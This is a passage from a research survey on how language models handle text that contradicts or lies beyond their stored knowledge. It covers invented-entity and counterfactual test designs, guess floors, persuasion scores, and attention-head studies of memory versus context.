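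Replies to open questions are harder to interpret. Jung and Gonen tested six models and found that 16 per cent of replies failed to decline when the models were asked whether an invented thing existed, and 33 per cent when they were asked what its name meant. A confident description is therefore not evidence that the model has encountered the name. Nor does a refusal show that the name is new to the model, because the models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones.

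A more useful check is to ask the test question without the context and count how often the model gives the assigned answer. This measures the problem that a familiar name would cause, though it doesn't show that the name is new.

### When the training data are closed

Most developers do not publish their training data, so none of these checks can prove that a name is new to their models. A web search covers only what the search engine indexes today, which may exclude deleted pages and private documents. A count of zero in Dolma is weak evidence about a model trained on other text, and Jung and Gonen note that Dolma stops in 2023 and misses anything coined later.

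The checks can show only that a name is not in wide use. That is often enough because, as with Mohammad Aziz, the test depends on the fact being new rather than the name. Once a test set is public, later models may train on it, and its entities would then no longer be new to them. *PhantomBench* and *MemoReason* both include procedures for generating new names.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar entity

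Studies sometimes treat other entities as if they were invented, though a model may have learned very different amounts about them.

| Entity | Example | What the model may have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | The drug tavoxidine | Nothing about the entity, only associations with the name |
| Real but obscure | Sonar Kollektiv, a record label from Berlin | A few facts, possibly wrong |
| Fictional but famous | The Millennium Falcon | Many facts, including that it is fictional |
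| Real but newer than the training data | A company founded after the cutoff | Usually nothing, but perhaps facts about its founders |

Obscure real entities are the closest substitute for invented ones in how models respond to them. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer across question types. The rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare real names (0.755) and much less with those for common ones (0.322). But a model can decline equally often for invented and rare names and still have learned something about some of the rare ones. Saynova and colleagues treat an entity with fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views as unlikely to be memorised, but this is only an estimate. Famous fictional entities are unsuitable wherever stored facts would interfere, because models can recall facts about them, such as who flew the Millennium Falcon.

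Using entities that appeared after a model was trained avoids odd-sounding names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest this as a more natural test for future work. This works only for models with a known training cutoff, and each new model needs a new set of entities.

### What a new name still gives away

Even a name that occurs nowhere can suggest an answer. Saynova and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete sentences about invented people. It gave Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship and "Hell" as Olre Hellspirit's place of origin. It gave philosophy as Nina Schopenhauer's field, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. For Balo Windhair it gave Canada, which was also among its most likely answers when the sentence began with "He" or "She" instead of a name.

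These clues are hard to remove completely. Saynova and colleagues used filters for names that suggest a country, for words shared by the name and the answer, and for common answers. GPT-2 XL still gave 1,771 consistent answers that none of the filters caught. More than half were about which country or region an invented city is the capital of, and the researchers suspect that the sound of the city's name influenced the answers. The problem is larger in real data. When Poerner and colleagues removed questions with personal names that hinted at the answer from an existing test, they lost between 56 and 63 per cent of the questions about nationality, native language and language used.

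Invented names made from real words contain more clues to their meaning. *PhantomBench* includes "levamisole dermatitis", which does not appear in Dolma. But levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so anyone with some medical knowledge could guess roughly what the phrase means.

Invented names also tend to take up more tokens, because a tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word but splits an unfamiliar string into several. This changes the length of the prompt and the number of activations for the name, so a difference in results between real and invented items may come from the splitting. Choosing real and invented names with equal token counts removes the difference in length. Scoring only the first token of an invented answer causes a related problem, because many other words may begin with that token.

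### Calculating a guess floor

Guessing from names and common answers can't be ruled out entirely, but a researcher can measure how far it would get. The guess floor is the best score among a few guessing rules, chosen in advance, that use the name and the question but not the fact:

$$F = \max_{g} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = a_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the name and question in item *i*, $a_i$ is the assigned answer, and $g(x_i)$ is the guess. The bracket is 1 if the guess matches the assigned answer and 0 otherwise.

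The following eight people are invented for illustration. In the matched set, each person's country fits their name where possible. The shuffled set has the same countries in a different order.

| Name | Country the name suggests | Matched set | Shuffled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luc Marvallon | France | France | Japan |
| Odile Brenassier | France | France | Brazil |
| Haruto Shimekawa | Japan | Japan | France |
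| Emi Torasaki | Japan | Japan | Kenya |
| Thiago Vendreira | Brazil | Brazil | Japan |
| Vask Orrin | none | Brazil | France |
| Plim Dorveth | none | France | France |
| Zeb Quorl | none | Kenya | Brazil |

Always answering "France" gets three out of eight right in both sets. Answering with the country the name suggests, or France when it suggests none, gets six right in the matched set but only two in the shuffled set. The guess floor is therefore 75 per cent for the matched set and 37.5 per cent for the shuffled set. A read-out that is correct for five of the eight people is below the floor for the matched set but above it for the shuffled set. Assigning each of the four countries to two people would lower the floor to 25 per cent, provided no person's country matched their name.

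In a real study, the second column should come from the model. Saynova and colleagues fill this role with prompts such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:", and they find common answers by replacing the name with "He" or "She". If a study uses a verbalizer, it needs a guess floor for both the verbalizer and the target model, because the two may associate the same name with different countries.

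Reading tests also need baselines that use simple rules to guess answers from the context. In the articles of Hermann and colleagues, where markers replace names, choosing the most frequent marker was correct for 33.2 per cent of the CNN test questions and 25.5 per cent of the Daily Mail ones. Excluding markers that appeared in the question raised these figures to 39.3 and 32.8 per cent. Hiding the names had no effect on this kind of guess.

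### What the design controls and what it costs

When every entity in a passage has a new name, the model has no stored facts about them that could help it answer or conflict with the text. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell until they had replaced about half of a passage's entities, then partly recovered as they replaced more. They attribute the drop to conflict with the real entities that remained.

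Unfamiliar names may themselves make reasoning harder for models. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced every entity, all nine of their models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The models gave the answer from the original Wikipedia text in only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of their failures on these questions, so they were rarely recalling it by mistake. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content makes reasoning easier. But the models may also have recalled some of the correct answers to the original questions, which would widen the gap even if they read both versions equally well. The drop is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how much unfamiliar names reduce accuracy.

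A model also has no stored representation of an invented entity. When it processes "Eiffel Tower", it can add what it has learned about the tower to the activations for those tokens. For "Staakess", it has only the spelling and the surrounding sentence. If a read-out finds a fact at the name of a famous building but not at the name of an invented town, it may be responding to this difference in stored knowledge rather than to whether the model represented the sentence's content.

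Finally, a text about an invented entity such as the Zogloxians may read more like a fantasy story than a history book, and a model may process it differently as a result. If a study compares only famous real entities with invented ones, the two groups differ both in how familiar they are and in whether they are real. This confound also matters for probes of truth and knowledge. Adding famous fictional entities and obscure real ones helps to separate the two effects.

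## What happens when the same questions are asked in both designs?

Basmov and colleagues built the Wollstonecraft and Zogloxian items to compare the two designs directly. They chose 50 questions from WebQuestions, a public set of simple factual questions, that ChatGPT could answer correctly without a context. They used ChatGPT's answers as the contexts of the supported items, then derived the other two versions with ChatGPT's help and checked every result by hand.

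The models tested were two versions of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model was instructed to give the shortest possible answer, or to return "None" if the text did not contain one. The GPT models received two wordings of this prompt, and the other models one. The score was F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

On plain statements, every model had perfect or near-perfect scores on the supported items and only slightly lower scores on the novel-entity items. On the counterfactual items, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 per cent with both prompts, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The false statements had almost no effect on GPT-4 with its other prompt, or on Llama 2 and Mixtral. The prompt that worked for GPT-4 explicitly required the answer to be an exact extract from the text, while the other only implied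 this.

The novel-entity scores help explain the low counterfactual scores. A model that can say what the Zogloxians fought for can evidently understand a sentence of that form, so its trouble with the false sentence about Wollstonecraft must have another cause. But there are only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points, and one or two of them may account for the small gap between supported and novel-entity items. The researchers also checked prior knowledge only with ChatGPT, so some counterfactual items may not have conflicted with what Llama 2 or Mixtral had learned.

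Models abstained in 93 per cent of their errors on plain counterfactual items. In the other 7 per cent, they answered from memory, for example giving "The Euro" after a text saying that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark. The memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues leaves out abstentions, so it would miss most of this effect. A model that failed on 35 of 100 items, with errors in these proportions, would have a ratio of only about 3 per cent.

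### When the right response is to abstain

Basmov and colleagues then changed each context so that it no longer answered the question. The table shortens the last two examples.

| Change | Context |
|---|---|
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. |
| Doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. |
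| If-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society would be fairer. |
| Would-clause | If their society were freer, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. |

The question is still what the Zogloxians fought for, but the correct answer is now "None". Most models handled negation well, but Mixtral did not. Expressions of doubt caused large drops in performance for Llama 2 and Mixtral but hardly affected GPT-3.5. Every model did much worse with modal verbs and conditionals. In 94.64 per cent of its errors on the changed sentences, ChatGPT answered as if they had not been changed.

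The researchers made the same changes to the supported and counterfactual items. A model that relied only on the text would score the same on all three versions. But with modal verbs and conditionals, the models scored lowest on the supported items, and all except Llama 2 tended to score highest on the counterfactual ones. The order was the opposite on plain statements.

Both orders arise because a model is more likely to abstain when a statement contradicts its prior knowledge, whether or not abstaining is correct. Abstaining is an error when the text says that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights, but it is correct when the text says only that she might have. Suppose a model overlooks the word "might" in 60 of 100 sentences. With invented names, it answers wrongly in all 60 cases and scores 40 per cent. If the false facts in the counterfactual versions make it abstain in half of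 those cases, it scores 70 per cent without handling "might" any better. Basmov and colleagues describe such responses as "right for the wrong reasons". Supported items, which agree with the model's prior knowledge, have the opposite effect and make it more likely to give an answer that the sentence does not justify.

These explanations are based on a manual analysis of 2,880 responses to supported and counterfactual items, 480 for each of the six sentence types. The table also includes the separate figure for ChatGPT on the novel-entity items.

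| Items | Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counterfactual | Abstained | 93% |
| Plain counterfactual | Answered from memory | 7% |
| Changed supported and counterfactual | Ignored the change | 48.25% |
| Changed counterfactual | Answered from memory | 22% |
| Changed novel-entity (ChatGPT) | Ignored the change | 94.64% |

Answers from memory were most common with negation (69.0 per cent) and doubt (16.22 per cent). One reason may be that negating a false statement produces a true one. "The Deutsche Mark is not the currency of Germany now" agrees with a model's prior knowledge, and "the euro" is a true answer that fits the text. That answer counts as an error only because the task requires an answer from the text alone. Negation also turns a supported item into a false statement, so the labels "supported" and "contradicting" describe the original sentence and may not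 fit the negated one.

Llama 2 answered from memory in 30 per cent of its errors, more often than the other models. This explains why its scores did not rise on the counterfactual versions of the modal and conditional items, where the correct response is to abstain rather than answer from memory. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama 2 understood the sentences.

Basmov and colleagues hypothesize a procedure that would produce these patterns, though they observed only the models' responses. If a model classifies the question as unanswerable from the text, it searches its stored knowledge for an answer and abstains if it finds none. If it classifies the question as answerable, it compares the text's answer with its stored one and tends to abstain if they differ. Telling the models to ignore their own knowledge raised the scores overall, and a second prompt asking whether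 the text supported the answer raised them for most models. The differences between the three versions shrank but did not disappear.

### Real and invented names across 122 relations

A model's answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure this change with two scores. Let $P_0(a)$ be the probability of answer *a* to a question about some entity, and $P_c(a)$ the probability of the same answer when the context *c* comes before the question. The persuasion score of the context is

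$$\psi(c) = \sum_a P_c(a)\,\log\frac{P_c(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the context. It is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score of a question about an entity is the average over contexts:

$$\chi = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c)$$

A model should be less susceptible to context when it already knows the entity. To test this, Du and colleagues took 122 relations from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they sampled 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more, such as a person called Udo König. They wrote 600 contexts per relation, split equally among plain statements, emphatic ones containing a word such as "definitely", and negated ones. The questions were open ("What is the capital of…?") or closed (yes-or-no). They tested six Pythia models and excluded invented names that occurred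 in the models' training data.

In Pythia-6.9b, the real entities were significantly less susceptible than the invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference for any question.

That leaves 49 open and 61 closed questions for which the expected difference was not significant. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may have known little about the real entities sampled for these questions. If so, many of the real names were almost as unfamiliar to it as the invented ones, and false statements about them created no conflict with prior knowledge. They found weak support for this in the open questions, where the difference correlated with how often the real entities appeared in the training text (coefficient −0.23), but no significant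 correlation in the closed ones. A non-significant difference does not show that the two groups are equal.

The scores may also hide differences. Each entity appears in only six of the 600 contexts, and the average weights every context equally. Susceptibility therefore depends mostly on how much statements about other entities change the answer, rather than on whether a model accepts a false statement about the entity in the question.

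Another difficulty is that the persuasion score depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose a question about a country's official language has only two possible answers, Portuguese and French, and the context gives French. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Country | P(French) without context | P(French) with context | Persuasion score | Rise in P(French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
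| Known | 1% | 60% | 2.09 | 59 points |
| Invented | 50% | 95% | 0.49 | 45 points |

The model is much more likely to give the context's answer for the invented country, but the persuasion score is about four times as high for the known one. Shifting the model away from a confident answer produces a large score, even if the model still often gives that answer. In tests of the score on Pythia-6.9b, contexts whose answer the model gave had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59 per cent of the open questions, but only 34 per cent of the closed ones.

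Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address the fact that the score shows how far the probabilities moved but not in which direction. In its simplest form, their targeted persuasion score is the change in the probability of a chosen answer $a^*$:

$$P_c(a^*) - P_0(a^*)$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the context moves the model away from the chosen answer. But the last column of the table shows that it too can be higher for the known country, because the invented one starts closer to the target. A study comparing the two designs should therefore also report how often the model gives the context's answer.

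### A generic noun instead of an invented name

Researchers can also reduce the influence of prior knowledge without using a false fact or a made-up word. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, did this by replacing "cats" with "pets". They were studying counterfactual conditionals such as "If cats were vegetarians", which imply that cats are not vegetarians. A counterfactual item instead states the false fact as true.

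The researchers tested GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet by comparing the probabilities of two endings to a sentence, such as "fish" and "cabbages". The table covers the larger sets of items that they generated from templates, and shows the share for which GPT-3 gave a higher probability to the ending corresponding to "fish".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Expected ending | Preferred "fish" |
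|---|---|---|---|
| None | Families would feed cats with… | fish | 85.3% |
| If cats were vegetarians… | Families would feed cats with… | cabbages | 28.7% |
| If cats were vegetarians… | In reality, families feed cats with… | fish | 72.0% |
| None | In fact, people feed the pets with… | either | 73.8% |
| If the pets were vegetarians… | In fact, people feed the pets with… | fish | 47.6% |
| Because the pets are vegetarians… | In fact, people feed the pets with… | cabbages | 32.2% |

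When the sentences are about cats, GPT-3 appears to understand the conditional well, mostly choosing cabbages for the imagined world and fish for the real one. When they are about pets, it chooses fish less than half the time if the sentence implies that the pets are not vegetarians. Some of its success with cats therefore probably came from knowing what cats eat.

The last two rows use almost the same words, so the difference between them, 15.4 percentage points, is the best measure of whether GPT-3 took account of the grammar. For the other models, the difference was between 0 and 9.1 points. The word "vegetarians" seems to have made cabbages more likely in both cases. An invented name does not prevent this kind of guess, because the clue is in the context.

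The generic noun also left much of the original preference in place. Without a first sentence, each of the five models preferred fish for the pets in 68.5 to 73.8 per cent of items. Many pets are cats, so this is not surprising. A generic noun avoids the odd spelling of an invented name, but researchers still have to measure which answer the model favours without the context.

Li, Yu and Ettinger also found that the more strongly a model preferred the real-world ending without a context, the more strongly it tended to prefer the other ending after the conditional. Strong prior knowledge therefore does not always make a contrary context harder to follow. The researchers suggest that models may have seen well-known facts more often in training, including in sentences that imagine them to be false.

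### A simple model of the three scores

The gap between novel-entity and counterfactual scores looks like a measure of what conflict costs, and sometimes it is. Suppose a model can read, recall or guess an answer, and that these succeed or fail independently:

- *r* is the chance that it reads the stated answer correctly;
- *k* is the chance that it recalls the true fact about the known entity;
- *g* is the chance that it guesses the stated answer when it has neither read nor recalled one;
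- *w* is the chance that it gives the answer it read when it also recalls a different one.

In a supported item, reading and recall lead to the same answer, so the model has to guess only if both fail. In a novel-entity item, there is nothing to recall. The expected scores are

$$S = r + (1-r)\,[k + (1-k)g]$$

$$N = r + (1-r)\,g$$

In a counterfactual item, the model can give the stated answer in three ways. It can read it and recall nothing, read it and prefer it to what it recalls, or do neither and guess it:

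$$C = r(1-k) + rkw + (1-r)(1-k)g$$

Subtracting the counterfactual score from the novel-entity score gives

$$N - C = rk(1-w) + k(1-r)g$$

The first term is the loss from conflict, the share of items where the model read the stated answer but gave another answer, or none, because of what it recalled. The second term covers items where the model did not read the stated answer. If it recalls the true fact for one of these items, that fact replaces a guess that might have matched the stated answer.

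The supported score makes a worse baseline, because

$$S - C = rk(1-w) + k(1-r)$$

The second term is now larger because it includes every supported item that the model failed to read but answered from memory. A study that compares only supported and counterfactual items will therefore overestimate how much conflict lowers performance, unless the model reads perfectly.

The following cases use hypothetical numbers. In the first, *r* is 0.9, *k* is 0.8, *g* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.7. Each later case changes only the values stated for it.

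| Case | *S* | *N* | *C* | *N* − *C* | Cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 98.2% | 91.0% | 68.6% | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Invented names reduce *r* to 0.75 in *N* only | 98.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% | 8.9 | 21.6 |
| Poor reading, easy guesses, no conflict (*r* = 0.5, *g* = 0.4, *w* = 1) | 94.0% | 70.0% | 54.0% | 16.0 | 0 |
| Mostly unknown facts (*k* = 0.2) | 92.8% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 5.6 | 5.4 |

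With the starting values, the gap is close to the true effect of contradicting what the model knows. If unfamiliar names make the text harder to read, the gap understates that effect by more than half, and if they made it harder still, the gap could disappear or reverse. In the third case, the gap is 16 points even though the model always follows what it reads. In the last case, the model resists a contradiction as often as in the first, but it knows so few of the facts that the gap almost disappears. Du and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the questions where real and invented entities did not differ significantly.

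The gap is therefore a good measure of the cost of conflict only if the model reads both versions equally well and has little chance of guessing the answers it fails to read. To compare models, the researcher also has to know how many of the facts each one can recall. Asking the questions without a context gives estimates of *k* for the known entities and *g* for the invented ones. The novel-entity score then gives

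$$r = \frac{N-g}{1-g}$$

and the equation for *C* can be solved for *w*. For the starting values, this gives the correct results, 0.9 and 0.7. In the second case it gives a *w* of about 0.89, because the equation wrongly assumes that the model also reads the counterfactual items poorly.

The plain statements of Basmov and colleagues nearly meet these conditions for GPT-3.5. The near-perfect novel-entity scores mean that *r* was close to 1, and selecting questions that ChatGPT could answer should have made *k* high. The gap of roughly 30 points or more is therefore mainly due to conflict with prior knowledge, though most of it came from abstentions. The modal and conditional items need a different model, because the correct response to them is to abstain.

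Assuming that reading and recall are independent is also a simplification. The correlation that Li, Yu and Ettinger found suggests that a model may handle statements that contradict well-known facts better than this assumption implies.

### Repeats on newer models

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent comparison of factual, counterfactual and fictional items in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They converted questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into sets of one to nine triples, then substituted other real entities to make counterfactual versions and invented entities to make fictional ones. Nine open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, had to restate the triples as ordinary sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful the sentences were on a scale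 of 1 to 5.

On the 912 items that had all three versions, Kimi's average rating was 4.49 for factual, 4.46 for fictional and 4.44 for counterfactual input. The counterfactual penalty, meaning the drop from factual to counterfactual ratings, was 0.049 points. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same sentences, the penalty was 0.177. Kimi agreed better with human ratings, but compared with people it overrated factual items by 0.35 points and counterfactual ones by 0.16. That difference is about four times the penalty in its ratings, so the penalty may come from the judge rather than the models.

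Conflict may still matter despite this result, because the models had learned few of these facts. When Kochelka and colleagues prompted them to classify the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual, even the best model was right only 54.2 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent by chance. The study may therefore resemble the case of mostly unknown facts in the table above. When a model had learned a fact, that fact could still override the input. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given an input that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but its output was 1620, the correct year.

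Two recent studies compare true texts with versions that use invented names, but reach different results. Gu and colleagues gave models such as GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 ten documents, including the two to four needed to answer each question. The models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Without any documents, they scored about 20 F1 points on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues found that even on questions whose answers the text stated directly, replacing the names, dates and numbers reduced accuracy by 7.0 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and 9.3 in OLMo-3-7B-Think.

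The source of the text may explain part of this difference. Tighidet and colleagues used Wikipedia introductions to famous topics, which the models had probably seen in training. Gu and colleagues generated new documents from a database, with almost the same wording for both versions, so the real names did not appear in familiar text. This matters for the mixture model because familiar text could raise the supported score independently of how hard the invented names are to read.

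Invented names can also make relevant documents harder to find. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a single search found fewer of the relevant documents when the names were invented. When GPT-5-mini had to answer from the search results, its advantage on real names was 4.0 points larger than when it answered from memory. A novel-entity item that requires a search therefore tests retrieval as well as reading.

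*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models perform similarly with ordinary objects, made-up words and improbable objects when they have to follow the state of things through a story. This suggests that unfamiliar words need not make a text much harder for models to follow. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that frontier models accept a context that contradicts their prior knowledge at rates from 6 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the task.

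Researchers have also begun to use the two designs together as standard checks. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a method that stores a document in a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about it later. One test uses invented entities, after a check that the original model answers questions about them at chance level. Another contradicts facts that the original model answers correctly, and counts answers that match the new facts separately from those that match the old ones. A third asks the same question about two copies of a real passage that differ only in one invented value, such as a name or date. The model has no prior knowledge that favors either value.

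Abstention remains difficult to test. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fail on unanswerable questions. When a question lacks necessary information, it accepts a request for clarification as an abstention, whereas Basmov and colleagues accepted only "None". A current model might reply that the text does not say what Wollstonecraft fought for, but that she is known for defending women's rights. One scoring rule would count this as a correct abstention with extra information, and another would count it as an answer from memory. Anyone repeating the modal and conditional items on current models would first have to decide how to score such replies, because the counterfactual versions are most likely to produce them.

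## What conflict does a contradicted fact cause inside the model?

When a prompt contradicts something a model has learned, the model has two candidate answers, one stated in the context and one stored in its weights. The memorization ratio and similar scores measure how often the model gives each answer, but not how it arrives at that answer. Researchers study this process by examining the model's activations while it processes counterfactual items. Because the two sources lead to different words in these items, researchers can track each word separately from layer to layer.

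### How a model arrives at one answer

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a head reads from the activations of earlier tokens and writes the result to the current one. If *N* is the last token of the prompt, the output of one head at that token is

$$z = \sum_j A_{Nj}\, W h_j$$

The attention weights $A_{Nj}$ sum to 1 and determine which tokens the head reads from, while the matrix *W*, which is fixed after training, determines what information it reads from them.

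Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", feed-forward networks can add information about Warsaw to the activation of "Poland". Attention heads at the last token can then move information about Warsaw from "Poland", or about London from "London".

After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the activation is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each component adds to each logit. With $u_{o^*}$ and $u_o$ as the vectors for the stated and the stored answer, a head's contribution to the contest is

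$$\Delta = u_{o^*} \cdot z - u_o \cdot z$$

A positive Δ favours the stated answer. Suppose a head raises the logit of London by 1.5 and the logit of Warsaw by 0.5. Its Δ is 1, which multiplies the odds of London against Warsaw by *e*, or about 2.7, if nothing else changes.

This calculation misses the indirect effects a head has by changing what later layers do. Researchers therefore also set a component's output to zero, run the prompt again and compare each answer's probability with its original value. They can also multiply the output by another number to strengthen, weaken or reverse it. If an answer's probability falls, the component mattered for that prompt, but it did not necessarily carry the answer, because it may be necessary for producing any sensible text.

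Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used this method to trace false statements about capitals through GPT-2 XL. Feed-forward networks mattered most in the early layers, and attention at the last token mattered most in the middle and late layers. The researchers then blocked attention from the last token to particular words, and found that information from the question reached the last token first. In later layers, the stored answer reached it mainly from the country's name in the context, and the stated answer from the false capital.

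Another prompt contained a true sentence about the capital followed by a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6 per cent of the time, but it now copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name.

### Memory heads and context heads

Early studies suggested that particular heads carry the model's stored answer and others the answer stated in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired almost 250 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 false prompts. They used 200 of these to measure which answer each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b favoured, then selected one "memory head" and one "in-context head". Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made the model give the stated city in 88 per cent of all the prompts and the stored one in only 4 per cent.

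Pushing the model towards the stored answer was harder than pushing it to copy. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall. Yu and colleagues warned that their mechanism might not generalise well, because the memory head specifically promoted geographical words. They also found that models adopted obscure false capitals more readily than well-known ones, whereas Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse for substitutes in longer passages.

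Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used CounterFact, which covers many more relations. They chose 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly and put a false version of each before the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96 per cent of cases. Attention contributed more to this than the feed-forward networks did. The most active heads all attended to the false word, whichever answer they favoured. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the heads favouring the true answer lower the logit of the false one rather than raise the logit of the true one.

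Jin and colleagues proposed the most general version, in which memory heads and context heads have opposite and possibly exclusive roles. Their method finds and removes the heads that work against one source. On average across eight models, removing the heads that work against memory raised its use from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing those that work against context raised its use from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. They selected the heads using only capitals, but called them universal because the method also worked on other relations. But the effect varied a great deal. In GPT-2 XL, the use of memory rose from 59.2 to 97.9 per cent for capitals but only from 41.5 to 53.1 per cent for continents.

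### Do the heads keep their roles?

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether a head has the same effect when the wording of the conflict changes. They gave the Gemma model three kinds of prompt about capitals: a question alone, a question after a single false sentence, and a question after a fluent passage supporting the false answer. Only six of the model's 26 attention layers and one of its 26 feed-forward networks made the stored answer more likely in all three cases when switched off.

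The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a single false sentence. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Head (layer, number) | False sentence: stated answer | False sentence: stored answer | Fluent passage: stated answer | Fluent passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
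| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

Li, Chen and Tong call these the top "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the stated answer would normally be called a memory head. Two of the four reversed their role when the conflict came in a fluent passage. The researchers conclude that the same head can contribute to both memory and context, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

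The reversal may be partly due to the stored answer's probability being only 3 per cent after a fluent passage, which left it little room to fall and meant that almost any disturbance could raise it. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing the other two heads still lowered the probability. The analysis covers only one model and one relation, but it shows that a head's role on one type of prompt may not hold for another.

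Removing the single most helpful head raised the probability of the stored answer after a fluent passage from 3 to 12 per cent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 per cent. Unexpectedly, removing the top ten raised it only to 14 per cent.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, asked whether the heads that favor the stored answer suppress statements the model has learned are false, or suppress copying in general, whether or not the statement is true.

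To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers repeated the experiment of Ortu and colleagues with the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads suppress only falsehoods, increasing their attention to a true answer should not make the model give that answer less often. But when the researchers multiplied that attention by ten, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time. Pythia mostly continued with "the" or "also" instead. As the second explanation predicts, the heads seem to discourage repetition, which helps the stored answer only when the repeated text is false.

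Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 items, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 per cent of these items but in only 23 per cent of the others. Many of the answers that looked like recovered memory could therefore have come from the name. The Pythia set had a smaller share of such items, and the gap between the two kinds of item was much smaller.

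Sentence structure also had a large effect, and the model copied most when the two sentences had the same form. In the original format, which uses the same sentence twice, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 cases. The count rose to 2,186 when the first sentence began "Consider" and then referred to the subject as "it". It fell to 10 when both sentences began "Many people know" and continued in the same way.

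The heads' behaviour also depended on the type of answer. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the stated answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

In a separate reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Together, these tests support the narrower claim that changing a few heads can change the outcome of a particular kind of conflict, but not the claim that there is a fixed division into heads for memory and heads for context.

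### Fakepedia

The attention-head studies mostly used one false sentence, almost identical to the sentence the model had to complete. Fakepedia, a dataset by Monea and colleagues, uses whole paragraphs. They started with facts for which GPT-2 XL gave the true object the highest probability, then replaced the objects to make 21,308 false triples. A language model wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph implying each one. In a harder version, the paragraph implies the false fact only through an intermediate false fact.

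An answer is "grounded" if it follows from the paragraph and "ungrounded" otherwise. When models had to choose between the object stated in the paragraph and the one stored in the model, without being told to rely on the text, Mistral 7B gave the grounded answer in 90 per cent of cases, Llama 2 70B in 73 per cent, and Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 Turbo in 1 per cent. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use only the text raised its rate to 28 per cent. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the rates of 1 and 28 per cent reflect a strong bias towards the stored answer.

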